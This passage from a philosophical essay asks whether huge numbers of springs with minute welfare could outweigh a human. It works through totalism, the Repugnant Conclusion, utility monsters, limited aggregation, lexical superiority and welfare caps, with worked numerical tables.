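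The gap makes an enormous difference for springs. Suppose everyone starts from zero, and we can give either 1 unit of welfare to a human or 10⁻¹⁵ of a unit to each of many springs. If utility equals welfare, 10¹⁵ springs match the human. If utility is the square root of welfare, each spring's gain is worth about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, so about 32 million springs are enough. If utility is the square of welfare, 10³⁰ springs are needed. The square root is an extreme case because it rises so steeply near zero. With the gentler curve 1 − e⁻ʷ, where w is welfare, the number is about 630 trillion. Any curve of this kind, which favours those with less, still reduces the number of springs needed in this example.

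Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to a single quantity. There were several ways to turn a ranking of lives into amounts, and Harsanyi was entitled to choose the one based on prospects. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this with asking whether one box is "twice the size" of another, which could mean twice the side length, surface area or volume. On this view, Sen and Weymark have no independent measure of welfare that Harsanyi's utilities could fail to match. But the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ would then also have to come from prospects. Someone would have to judge what risk of a minute's human pain is worth taking to relax one spring for a minute, and measuring the spring's force or energy would not determine that risk.

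## What follows for springs if value is the sum of welfare?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed set of individuals, but many choices, such as manufacturing mattress springs or having a child, change which individuals exist. Totalism is the view that one outcome is better than another when its sum of welfare is greater, whoever exists in it. If each spring has even a little positive welfare, totalism implies that it would be better, other things being equal, to have enough springs instead of all of humanity. Several rival theories avoid this result, but only while the springs don't yet exist.

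### Oysters before springs

The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart described a problem of this form in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He compared a million-year life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an oyster-like life that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. Each hour of the oyster-like life is worth a little, so if it lasts long enough, it is worth more in total than the million-year life. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant and thought they would be wrong.

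Roger Crisp turned the comparison into a story in his 1997 book on John Stuart Mill. An angel offers a soul waiting to be born a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul picks Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. Haydn lived to 77. If one hour of his life is worth a thousand of the oyster's, the oyster has the better life once it passes 77,000 years, but most people would still choose Haydn's.

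Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion varies the number of lives instead of their length. According to it, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have an excellent quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit later compared the sum of their happiness to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

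Someone who thinks, like Lewis, that welfare in different lives has no sum can reject Parfit's conclusion but can't answer the angel this way, because the oyster's pleasures all belong to one subject. One can answer both cases by holding that some amount of the best things in life is better than any amount of mild pleasure. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) tries to defend this view, a form of lexical superiority.

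McTaggart, Crisp and Parfit all specify that the small lives contain some welfare, but a spring may have none. In this respect, the spring case resembles an example in Plato's *Philebus*. Socrates describes a life of perfect pleasure lived with the mind of an oyster, unable to appreciate any of it, and his companion Protarchus stops defending pleasure as the good. A hedonist can answer that pleasure has to be conscious, so a creature that is aware of nothing has no pleasure, however long it lives, and the same may be true of a spring.

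### From people to insects

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, applies Parfit's reasoning to animals. He assumes classical utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. His version of Parfit's argument starts with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, since twice as many people are almost as happy. Four million people with 999,998 units each seem better still, and so on until everyone has one unit.

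By that point the population size has more than 301,000 digits. For a totalist, a population of only 10¹² + 1 people with one unit each is already better than the original million people, who have 10¹² units between them. The long series is meant to persuade people who aren't yet totalists, since each step sounds reasonable by itself.

Sebo then replaces the people who have one unit each with ants. If the ants would have less pleasure than humans on average but more in total, it would be better to create the ants, other things being equal. One could avoid this conclusion by rejecting hedonism, totalism or the requirement to produce the best outcome, but Sebo would rather accept it. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that this one would seem implausible even if it were true, because humans are self-interested, prejudiced against other species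 and bad at thinking about large numbers.

In practice he expects much less to change, and he guesses that utilitarians won't have to prioritise creating insects in the near future. Nobody knows how to give large numbers of insects good lives, particularly when a species produces many young and most of them die early. Insects may also have more pain than pleasure, in which case creating more of them would make things worse. Because humanity will probably determine how many beings exist in the distant future and how well they live, helping people now might do more for total welfare than helping insects.

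Sebo still thinks people should give insects far more weight than they do, for example in decisions about farming and deforestation. He also discusses climate change, which might favour small animals over large ones. If small animals have good lives on the whole, a warmer world could have lower average welfare but higher total welfare, at least for a time.

The same reasoning extends to smaller creatures. Sebo cites an estimate that Earth has between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each. Living humans have roughly 7 × 10²⁰ neurons in total, less than 1 per cent of the lower figure. Sebo thinks the chance that nematodes are sentient is very low, so their weight also depends on how much a very small chance of sentience should count.

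His practical limits apply unevenly to springs. If being stretched is what feels bad, springs are easy to help, because anyone can let go of them. They don't produce short-lived young, and factories already make them by the million. But uncertainty about whether their lives are good is a much bigger obstacle for springs than for insects. An insect avoids some things and approaches others, whereas the pleasures and pains of a freely swinging spring might cancel exactly. A utilitarian who knew that springs felt something might still not know whether a new mattress factory would raise or lower total welfare.

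In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books including one by Sebo, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) defend only the conditional claim that if certain ethical principles are correct, then humanity deserves "radical deprioritization", given recent work on animals and computers. They acknowledge that someone could find this absurd enough to reject the principles. With springs, one can also deny that they have welfare, which is harder to do for bees.

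### The utility monster

In his best-known objection to utilitarianism, Nozick imagines a utility monster, a single being that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Its gains outweigh the losses of many, so utilitarians seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it. Parfit replied that the monster's life would need to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone's we know (quoted in Barta 2024, *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*). The gap between its life and ours would resemble the gap between our lives and those of barely conscious creatures such as contented oysters. Parfit thought we can't imagine such a life even dimly, which weakens the example. Barta answers that a theory has to deal with possible monsters as well as actual ones, and that someone might build one.

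A million springs, which would fit in a warehouse, are easier to picture than a life a million times better than Haydn's. Barta defines the most extreme kind of utility monster as someone who always gains more from extra goods than anyone else would, however much they already have. A single spring doesn't meet this definition, because it can gain nothing more once it is at rest, but a large enough supply of springs does, because there is always another one to relax.

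Lewis's objection that no one feels the total applies to the springs but not to the monster, which feels all of its own welfare. A painist can put one human ahead of any number of springs, but would have to put the monster ahead of every human if it were in greater pain than any of them.

Sebo adds that whether a being counts as a monster depends on where one starts. Much larger beings would see an expanded human population as a case of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, while much smaller ones would see it as a case of Nozick's utility monster. At the original rate of 10¹⁵ springs to one person, a totalist would leave a hundred trillion springs stretched to spare someone a minute of pain, and hardly anyone finds that monstrous. This gives us good reason to distrust our reactions to both cases, but it doesn't show that the numbers are right.

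Artificial minds could outweigh humans individually or through their numbers. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy a program quickly and exactly, so digital minds might soon outnumber people. They also consider minds of different sizes, from "thermostat-like" ones to minds with more computing power than the whole human population. If welfare increases more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, a fixed budget produces the most welfare when spent on vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare increases faster than cost, a few giant minds are best. They think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were best. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper doesn't distinguish between one mind outweighing many people and many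 minds doing so collectively. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, discuss utility monsters in arguing against legal personhood for AI. They argue that current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. Their main worry is about rights. As Hoel (2026) explains in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, AIs with the vote would soon outweigh all human voters because people can clone them. Votes count equally however little the voters feel, so this problem would arise even if the copies felt nothing.

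### Creating springs and helping springs

Shulman and Bostrom separate the creation of new minds from the question of how to share the world with them once they exist. For springs, this distinction determines whether the rivals to totalism imply anything different from it.

Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main rival views. Let S be the sum of everyone's welfare and n the number of individuals. Totalism ranks outcomes by S, and averagism ranks them by S/n. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount α for each individual and rank outcomes by S − αn, so an extra life improves an outcome only if its welfare is above α. Variable-value views multiply the average by a function g(n) that rises with n but levels off. They behave roughly like totalism for small populations and like averagism for large ones.

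Suppose one human has a welfare of 100 and each of a million springs has 0.001. Together the springs have 1,000, ten times as much as the human. For the critical-level view, let α be 1. For the variable-value view, let g(n) = 1,000n/(n + 999), which is 1 for a single individual and never quite reaches 1,000.

In the first choice, only the human exists, and someone can add the springs without affecting the human. In the second, the human and the springs already exist, and a benefactor can either raise the human's welfare from 100 to 200 or raise every spring's from 0.001 to 0.002.

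| View | Human alone | Springs added | Existing human helped | Existing springs helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 100 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Averagism | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| Critical-level view | 99 | −998,901 | −998,801 | −997,901 |
| Variable-value view | 100 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 2.10 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable. Adding the springs makes things much better on totalism and much worse on the other three views. But on all four views, helping the existing springs is better than helping the existing human.

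The four views agree in the second choice because n is 1,000,001 whichever option the benefactor picks. With n fixed, S/n, S − αn and (S/n) × g(n) all go up exactly when S goes up, so all four views rank the options by the sum, whatever the welfare figures are. Theories that philosophers designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion therefore don't help someone choose between a person and a mattress that already exists.

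Even for new springs, the rival views avoid one strange result but imply another. On the critical-level view above, each new spring lowers the value of the world by 0.999, so making a mattress with a thousand slightly contented springs lowers it by 999. Adding a person who lives in misery, at a welfare of −500, lowers it by 501. The view therefore implies that creating the miserable person is better than making the mattress. Greaves calls results of this type the Sadistic Conclusion, and averagism and the variable-value view have them too. If the world contains one human at 100, adding a second at −10 lowers the average to 45, while adding the million springs lowers it to almost zero.

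One could lower the critical level α to 0.0001. Each new spring then improves the world by 0.0009, and enough of them are again better than any number of flourishing people. Giving springs their own critical level helps only if that level exactly equals their welfare. If it is lower, enough springs outweigh any number of flourishing people, and if it is higher, making enough springs is worse than creating a miserable person.

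Greaves also discusses a view that doesn't rank fixed populations by the sum. On Theodore Sider's "Geometrism", the welfare of the best-off individual counts in full, that of the next is divided by r, that of the one after by r², and so on, where r is slightly more than 1. (Lives with negative welfare have a separate series.) If r is 1.01, the million springs add only about 0.1 to the human's 100, and doubling their welfare adds another 0.1, so the benefactor should help the human. But the view favours inequality. If Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20, their combined value is about 119.8. If Jim gives Bob 40 units so that both have 60, it falls to about 119.4. Sider offered Geometrism only as a counterexample to a claim about variable-value views, not as a serious proposal.

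Other philosophers deny that we have any moral reason to create happy individuals. Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Applied to springs, this view would make running a mattress factory morally neutral as far as the springs' own welfare goes.

This idea is difficult to turn into a ranking. Suppose that adding a spring with welfare 0.001 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and that adding the same spring with welfare 0.002 does too. Then the two additions must be equally good, although the second is better for the spring and worse for nobody. John Broome raised this problem for people. One way to avoid it is to count only individuals who will exist whatever we choose, but that would still include every spring in an existing mattress.

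### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Parfit hoped someone would find a "Theory X" that avoided all the unacceptable conclusions. Gustaf Arrhenius and others have since proved that no theory can satisfy all the conditions in certain sets, even though each condition seems very hard to deny. A simple argument of this kind shows how the conflict arises, for springs as well as for people.

World A contains one human with a welfare of 100. In world B, the human has 101, and there are also 999,999 springs with 0.001 each. B is better for the human, and every spring it adds has positive welfare, so B seems better than A. World C contains a million individuals with 0.002 each. It has as many individuals as B, but welfare is equally distributed and the total is higher, at 2,000 instead of about 1,101, so C seems better than B. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A,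 although nobody in C has more than 0.002.

To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that making the human better off and adding slightly contented springs can make the world worse, that an equal world with a higher total can be worse than an unequal one of the same size, or that "better than" isn't transitive. The argument doesn't depend on totalism. An averagist rejects the step from A to B but accepts the step from B to C, while Sider's view allows the first step but not the second.

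Some of Arrhenius's theorems don't use the assumption about additions and require only that a theory avoid sadistic results. *One more axiological impossibility theorem* notes that all such results include a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Accepting that conclusion and its close variants therefore avoids all the theorems at once, and Greaves points out that totalism satisfies every other condition in them. She adds that giving up talk of better and worse outcomes doesn't help, because Arrhenius proved similar results about what one ought to choose.

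The theorems assume welfare levels, so they don't challenge the view that springs have none. But they make it much harder for anyone who grants each spring a welfare level of 0.001 to treat totalism as an eccentric, easily replaced theory.

### Should a theory have to avoid the conclusion?

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists and including Sebo, agree that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that other features of the theory may be decisive. They add that many plausible principles imply the conclusion, and that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, though they don't rule out other reasons for doubt. They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion itself, and they have different reasons for agreeing.

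Some philosophers distrust the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. People have a poor grasp of huge numbers and of how small amounts add up. They may also imagine themselves in the populations they compare and prefer the one where they would live well. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that opposition to the conclusion rests on a bare appeal to this intuition. These doubts also apply to springs, probably with more force, because nobody has an intuitive grasp of 10¹⁵ of anything and no one comparing a human with a heap of springs imagines being a spring.

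People may also misjudge lives that are barely worth living, either by picturing them as bad or by failing to notice that such lives could be quite like their own. Describing a human life in more detail can correct the mistake by helping readers see some good in it. A more detailed description of a spring just gives its stiffness and length, so if someone sees no good in the spring's life, there is no obvious way to show that they have missed something. Some of the 29 also doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context, and that doubt is much stronger for a spring than for a person.

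Another argument in the statement concerns lives that no one can affect. Suppose the world already contains 10³⁰ springs with practically no welfare. Adding ten billion people at 100 raises the average by about 10⁻¹⁸, while adding ten trillion people at 1 raises it by about 10⁻¹⁷. Averagism now favours the larger population with the poorer lives, the sort of result it was supposed to avoid. Zuber and colleagues use past people as their example of an unaffected group, and note that even average utilitarianism implies repugnant conclusions in such cases. Spears (2019), in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, also argues that changing the theory does not avoid the problem. If springs or atoms have a minute amount of welfare, they form a far larger unaffected group than past people do, so anyone who thinks they have it has less reason than other people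 to prefer averagism.

But the statement defends theories of value, not the claim that springs have any welfare to count. In Parfit's example, everyone agrees that the additional people have lives, and the only dispute is about how to rank the populations. If the spring argument leads to an absurd conclusion, the definition of feeling may be at fault. A totalist who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion for people can therefore consistently reject the conclusion about springs.

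The statement also mentions that the conclusion may never matter in practice, because the enormous populations it requires may be impossible. This defence is much weaker for springs, because 10¹⁵ springs contain a billion tonnes of steel, roughly half of what the world produces in a year.

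## Can one human count for more than any number of simple systems?

One human can count for more than any number of springs that each feel a little, but every theory with this result has a drawback. A lexical view has to place a break somewhere between humans and springs. Limited aggregation makes the choice between two groups depend on who else needs help. A cap on the springs' total makes each spring matter less as their number grows. Giving springs a lower moral status has none of these drawbacks, but it only raises the number of springs needed to outweigh the human.

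### Higher and lower goods

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill wrote that one pleasure is higher in quality than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) trace similar ideas from the eighteenth century to two 1986 discussions, by James Griffin and Parfit. Griffin argued that fifty years with good relationships, real achievements and an appreciation of beauty are better than any number of years barely worth living. Parfit compared a "Century of Ecstasy" with a "Drab Eternity" in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. He thought each day of the eternity would be worth something, but no number of such days could be as good for him as the century. His 2016 paper on the Repugnant Conclusion applies the same idea to whole populations.

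These arguments don't carry over easily to springs. Mill's test requires a judge who has had both pleasures, and nobody has been both a person and a spring. Most choices between people and springs also have little to do with the best things in life. Relieving a toothache for a minute, for example, is worth doing but isn't one of the things that make a human life great. A lexical view that puts the toothache ahead of 10¹⁵ stretched springs has to be about suffering instead. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* describes such views, on which some amount of one bad thing is worse than any amount of another. Agony is an obvious candidate for the worse thing, but a moderate toothache may not be bad enough.

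Lexical superiority can also block the spring argument at either step 5 or step 7, depending on whether it applies to the amount of a pleasure or to its value, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish. If small feelings never add up to as much feeling as a human has, step 5 is false. If they do, but their value never matches the value of the human's feeling, then the springs can feel more than the human, and the argument fails only at step 7. A hedonist who still holds that more pleasure is always better has to reject step 5.

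### A chain from a human to a spring

Call one good strongly superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. Call it weakly superior if some number of units, perhaps a large one, is better than any number of units of the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a theorem about chains of goods, developing work that they began in *Millian superiorities* (2005). It assumes that:

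- for any two collections of goods, either one is better or they are equally good;
- if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C;
- adding another unit of the same good always makes a collection of that good better.

Given these assumptions, if the first member of a finite chain is weakly superior to the last, then at least one member is weakly superior to the next.

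To prove this, take three goods: relieving a minute of pain for a human, for a mouse and for a spring. Suppose that relieving a hundred humans is better than relieving any number of springs. If it is also better than relieving any number of mice, the break falls between humans and mice. If it isn't, then relieving some number of mice, say a million, is at least as good as relieving the hundred humans. Relieving those million mice must then be better than relieving any number of springs, so the break falls between mice and springs. The same reasoning can be repeated for each link in a longer chain.

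A longer chain runs from a human to a mouse, an insect, a network of eight neurons, a thermostat and a spring, all of which are still assumed to feel something. Anyone who thinks that enough humans outrank any number of springs has to find one of the five steps at which enough systems of one kind outrank any number of the next.

Many people might put the break between humans and mice, whose last common ancestor probably lived less than 100 million years ago. A line of parents and offspring runs from a living human back to that ancestor and forward again to a living mouse. No animal on the line differs much from its parents, yet the break would have to fall between a parent and its own offspring. The same method works for the gap between mice and insects. To get from an insect to the eight-neuron network, we can remove neurons one at a time.

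A thermostat differs more clearly from a spring because it has a sensor and a separate fuel supply, so a break at this last link would be less arbitrary. But that break would leave thermostats on the same side as humans, so enough of them could still outweigh a person.

### The start of feeling

The point where feeling begins looks like a better place for the break, because the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing isn't arbitrary. A break there also needs no special theory of value, since any amount above zero exceeds any multiple of zero.

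However, this reply contradicts what we granted. If springs feel a little, all six members of the chain are above the line where feeling begins. If springs feel nothing, relieving them does no good, and a totalist can ignore them without appealing to lexical superiority. The start of feeling is a good reason to leave springs out of the sum, but not to rank a human above any number of things included in it.

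A defender could choose a more demanding and less arbitrary threshold than 5,000 neurons, such as the ability to care about one's own future. But the simplest creature above that threshold might care only faintly, and only about the next few seconds of its life. It is hard to see why relieving some number of these creatures should be better than relieving any number of creatures just below them.

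### How sharp is the break?

The theorem requires only weak superiority between neighbours, which can be less dramatic than it sounds. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods worth 5, 3 and 2, in which each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the one before. Applied to humans, mice and springs, it gives these values:

| Number relieved | Humans | Mice | Springs |
|---|---|---|---|
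| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5.25 | 3.5 |
| Limit for any number | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Three mice outweigh one human and three springs outweigh one mouse, but no number of springs outweighs one human. So a single individual never outweighs every possible number of the next kind. Weak breaks remain, since two humans outweigh any number of mice and two mice outweigh any number of springs, but neither break requires a huge difference between an individual of one kind and an individual of the next.

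In this example, however, relieving three springs is better than relieving one mouse, yet replacing each of three mice with three springs lowers the value from 5.25 to just under 4. This violates Weak Independence, the principle that replacing part of a collection with something at least as good never makes the collection worse. In *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, Cato (2026) proves that weak superiority implies strong superiority if we accept this principle along with completeness and transitivity. So if a hundred humans outrank any number of springs, one human does too, and somewhere in the chain a single individual must outrank any number of individuals of the next kind.

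This is a problem for Griffin, who wanted enough of a higher good to outrank any amount of a lower one, while allowing a large amount of the lower good to outweigh a small amount of the higher. The problem is worse when the goods belong to separate subjects. Within one life, a tenth identical pleasure may well add less than the first. But it is hard to see why releasing a spring in Leeds should do less good because someone else has just released one in Osaka.

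Parfit hoped that imprecision would help, since two very different goods may not be exactly equal even when neither is better. Allowing that some collections can't be compared does make the break less sharp. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if the first good is weakly superior to the last, there must still be two neighbouring goods such that, for some number of the earlier one, no number of the later one is better.

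### Claims that are close enough to count

Limited aggregation deals with whom to help and can leave open which outcome is better. Its best-known example comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour to run, and Jones's injury won't get worse if he waits, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

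Unlike Taurek, Scanlon would let the number of people count when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one, as Tomlin (2017) explains in *On Limited Aggregation*. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns this into a rule. Everyone who stands to gain has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Among the claims that count, one should satisfy those with the greatest total strength.

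Suppose a death has a strength of 8, paraplegia 4, a lost limb 2, a lost finger 1 and a headache 0.001. Suppose also that a claim counts if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim. A lost limb then counts against a death, but a lost finger doesn't.

| Choice | All claims added | Only claims that count | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | 8 or 10 | 8 or 10 | The five |
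| 1 death or 1 million headaches | 8 or 1,000 | 8 or 0 | The one |
| 1 death or 3 lost limbs and 1 million headaches | 8 or 1,006 | 8 or 6 | The one |

The quarter is an invented figure, so a critic can fairly ask where the real line comes from. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, bases the line on what people may do for themselves. A person may use their own money to prevent their own paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, though saving the stranger would be admirable, but they may not do the same to prevent a headache. A claim counts if the person who has it could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim while showing no more self-concern than morality allows.

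Voorhoeve also reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving one life, but that preventing headaches never should. Another 31 per cent would always save the life, and only 4 per cent thought that preventing enough cases of either should take priority. He warns that the sample isn't representative. As further support, he cites the public outrage in Oregon after officials recommended in 1990 that tooth capping take priority over treatment for life-threatening appendicitis because it was more cost-effective.

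### Objections from additional people

Halstead argues in *The Numbers Always Count* (2016) that limited aggregation gives irrelevant alternatives too much influence. Suppose a rescuer can save either five limbs, with a total weight of 10, or a hundred fingers, with a total weight of 100. Fingers count against limbs, so the rescuer should save the fingers. If saving one dying person, with a weight of 8, becomes a third option, the fingers drop out because they don't count against a death. The rescuer should then save the limbs, which outweigh the death. The rescuer therefore has a reason to find out whether the dying person can be reached, despite knowing that this person won't be saved either way.

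Voorhoeve replies that ordinary promises work similarly. Taking in an asylum seeker would be generous but isn't a duty, and someone with a spare room decides against it. Then an old friend asks to stay, as the host once promised he could. It would be wrong to turn the friend away just for privacy, but the host may turn him away to take in the asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what the host may do even if the friend never gets the room. This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality, but it is less clear that the rescuer shows the dying person any respect by letting him die to save limbs instead of fingers.

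Groups with a mixture of claims cause more trouble, because "the strongest competing claim" is then ambiguous. On one of the two readings Tomlin considers, each claim is compared with the strongest claim in the opposing group. If one person in the first group faces death (worth 8) and five in the second each face the loss of a limb (worth 10 in total), the rescuer should save the five. Now suppose three people who would each lose a finger join the first group, and a billion such people join the second. The three fingers count because they compete only with limbs, and they raise the first group's total to 11. The billion fingers don't count because they compete with a death. The rescuer should therefore switch to the first group, even though it gained only three people and the second gained a billion with the same injury.

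Alternatively, one could compare every claim with the strongest claim in either group. Suppose a lifeboat crew is on its way to save a hundred people from losing a finger (total weight 100) instead of five from losing a limb (total weight 10). The crew then learns that someone in the first group is also dying. The fingers no longer count, because losing one is too minor compared with dying, so the first group's total falls to 8 and the crew should turn round to save the second group. This view therefore makes the first group less worth saving once the crew learns that it could save a life there as well.

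*Always Aggregate* (Horton 2018) extends Tomlin's argument into a dilemma for every form of limited aggregation. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, presents a version with the injuries used here:

| | First option | Second option | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 death (8) | 5 lost limbs (10) | Second |
| Second choice | 100 paraplegias (400) | 1,000 lost fingers (1,000) | Second |
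| Both choices combined | 1 death and 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Disputed |

If the second option wins the combined choice, some additions have perverse effects. The dying person would win against a thousand lost fingers alone, but adding a hundred paraplegias to the dying person's side and only five lost limbs to the other would make the dying person's side lose. If the first option wins, two losing groups win just by joining together.

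Hart thinks the first of these results would be devastating but the second is acceptable. Every version of limited aggregation has to allow the second, because one could also pair the death with the fingers and the paraplegias with the limbs. The death and the paraplegias would then win separately too, so which groups win separately already depends on the pairing. He compares this with football, where a team may lose even though each of its players is better than their counterpart, because the other team's players work well together.

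The comparison needs some defence, because patients don't play as a team. A supporter of limited aggregation can say that patients' claims interact morally, since on this view whether a claim counts depends by definition on what it competes with. That is consistent, but critics find this dependence hard to believe. In *The relevance view*, Mann also defends and extends the approach in reply to Tomlin.

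Horton also argues from series of decisions. Suppose a million and one people take turns facing an hour of agony, while each of the others faces an hour of mild headache. If rescuers always prevent the agony, each person escapes one hour of agony but has a million hours of headaches, or about 114 years. Most people would surely choose the agony. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that such cases make limited aggregation conflict with certain principles about choices over time, and that the principles are at fault. Whoever is right about people, the argument doesn't extend to springs, because a spring never takes the human's place.

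### When every claimant is a spring

Under limited aggregation, if a minute of relief gives a person a claim of 1 and a spring a claim of 10⁻¹⁵, the springs' claims don't count and the person wins against any number of springs. Hart observes that full aggregation would favour the football viewers over Jones even if each viewer's loss were only as bad as a fleeting itch. Limited aggregation avoids this result for itches, and therefore for springs too.

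Springs can still count under this rule. When only springs have claims, the claims are equally strong and all of them are relevant, so someone choosing between two mattresses should relieve the one with more stretched springs. The rule gives springs a lot of weight in a world without people or animals, but hardly any in ours.

It also protects only large claims, whoever has them. If a person's discomfort were so slight that relieving it was worth only four times as much as relieving one spring, the spring's claim would be barely large enough to count, and five springs would outweigh the person. A mouse in agony, however, would outweigh any number of springs. This is an advantage over a view that puts humans first.

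Voorhoeve's test of self-concern is hard to apply to a spring, because a spring has no duties to strangers and makes no choices. The same is true of a newborn baby, but we can still ask what an adult could reasonably want on the baby's behalf. For a spring, the answer presumably depends on how much the spring could gain. If the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is even roughly right, nobody could reasonably put one spring's relief ahead of a person's.

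### Capping the total

One can also let the badness of the springs' suffering level off as their number grows. Let S be the plain sum of the springs' suffering, measured so that a minute of the human's pain counts as 1, and let its badness be

B = C × (1 − e^(−S/C))

where C is the cap. When S is small, B is almost equal to S, so a few springs count nearly in full. As S grows, B approaches C but never reaches it.

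With a cap of ½, 10¹⁵ springs (S = 1) have a badness of about 0.43, and 10¹⁶ springs (S = 10) have almost exactly 0.5. The human's badness of 1 therefore outweighs that of any number of springs. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that philosophers have used the same device in population ethics to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

A cap for springs alone is hard to justify. Combining the suffering of humans and springs into a single S does not help, because B still increases whenever S does, so enough springs would still outweigh the human.

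Suppose, then, that humans and springs each have a separate cap of ½. One person's minute of pain has a badness of 0.43, and a million people's has 0.5, so a million people in pain would be only about 16 per cent worse than one. The springs would also outweigh the human again, because both sums go through the same formula.

A much higher cap for humans reduces both problems but doesn't remove the first. If the cap is a million, then once ten million people are in pain, one more adds only about 1/22,000 as much badness as the first did. How much it matters to treat someone's toothache would then depend on how many other people had toothache, including strangers on other continents.

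One could cap only the springs' suffering and leave human suffering uncapped. Choosing which beings get a cap then raises the same questions as the break in the chain. If springs, thermostats and eight-neuron networks each have a separate cap of ½, large numbers of all three will together approach a badness of 1½, more than the human's 1. The cap therefore has to cover all simple systems jointly, which requires deciding which systems are simple.

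Even among springs, the cap has an odd effect on the value of helping. Suppose 10¹⁷ springs are suffering, so that S is 100, and someone releases 99 per cent of them. The badness falls from 0.5 to 0.43, only 14 per cent of the possible improvement. Releasing the last 1 per cent achieves the other 86 per cent.

### Ranking beings by status

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that a unit of welfare matters more in a being of higher moral status. Rethink Priorities contrasts this hierarchical view with Peter Singer's unitarian view, on which moral status doesn't come in degrees. According to Sebo (2019), Kagan defends a "limited hierarchy", in which people have higher status than animals, some animals have higher status than others, and all people have equal status.

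On this view, one multiplies welfare by status before adding it up. If a human has a status of 1 and a spring has a status of s and a welfare of w, the number of springs needed to match one unit of human welfare is

N = 1/(s × w)

With w at 10⁻¹⁵ and s at 1, N is 10¹⁵. If s is a millionth, N rises to 10²¹. At a gram each, those springs would weigh about a six-millionth as much as the Earth. The practical difference is great, but the argument allows for any finite number of springs. Giving the springs a lower status would block it only if that status were zero or so small that no finite number of springs could make up for it. The second case would be lexical superiority again.

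Giving springs a low status also risks discounting them twice for the same reason. A spring has 10⁻¹⁵ of a human's welfare because it is so simple. Anyone who also gives it a low status for being simple needs to explain why its simplicity should count again.

Kagan's case for the hierarchy is controversial too. Sebo finds it surprisingly strong, but objects that it relies on intuitions about simplified cases, and that these intuitions are likely to be biased in favour of our own species. The review essay *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* rejects two of its main premises, that moral standing ultimately depends on agency and that treating equal interests equally would demand too much of us. If moral standing does require agency and springs have none, they have no standing for a weight to reduce. But then Kagan's answer to the spring argument would come from his account of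 who has standing, not from the hierarchy.

### From headaches to a death

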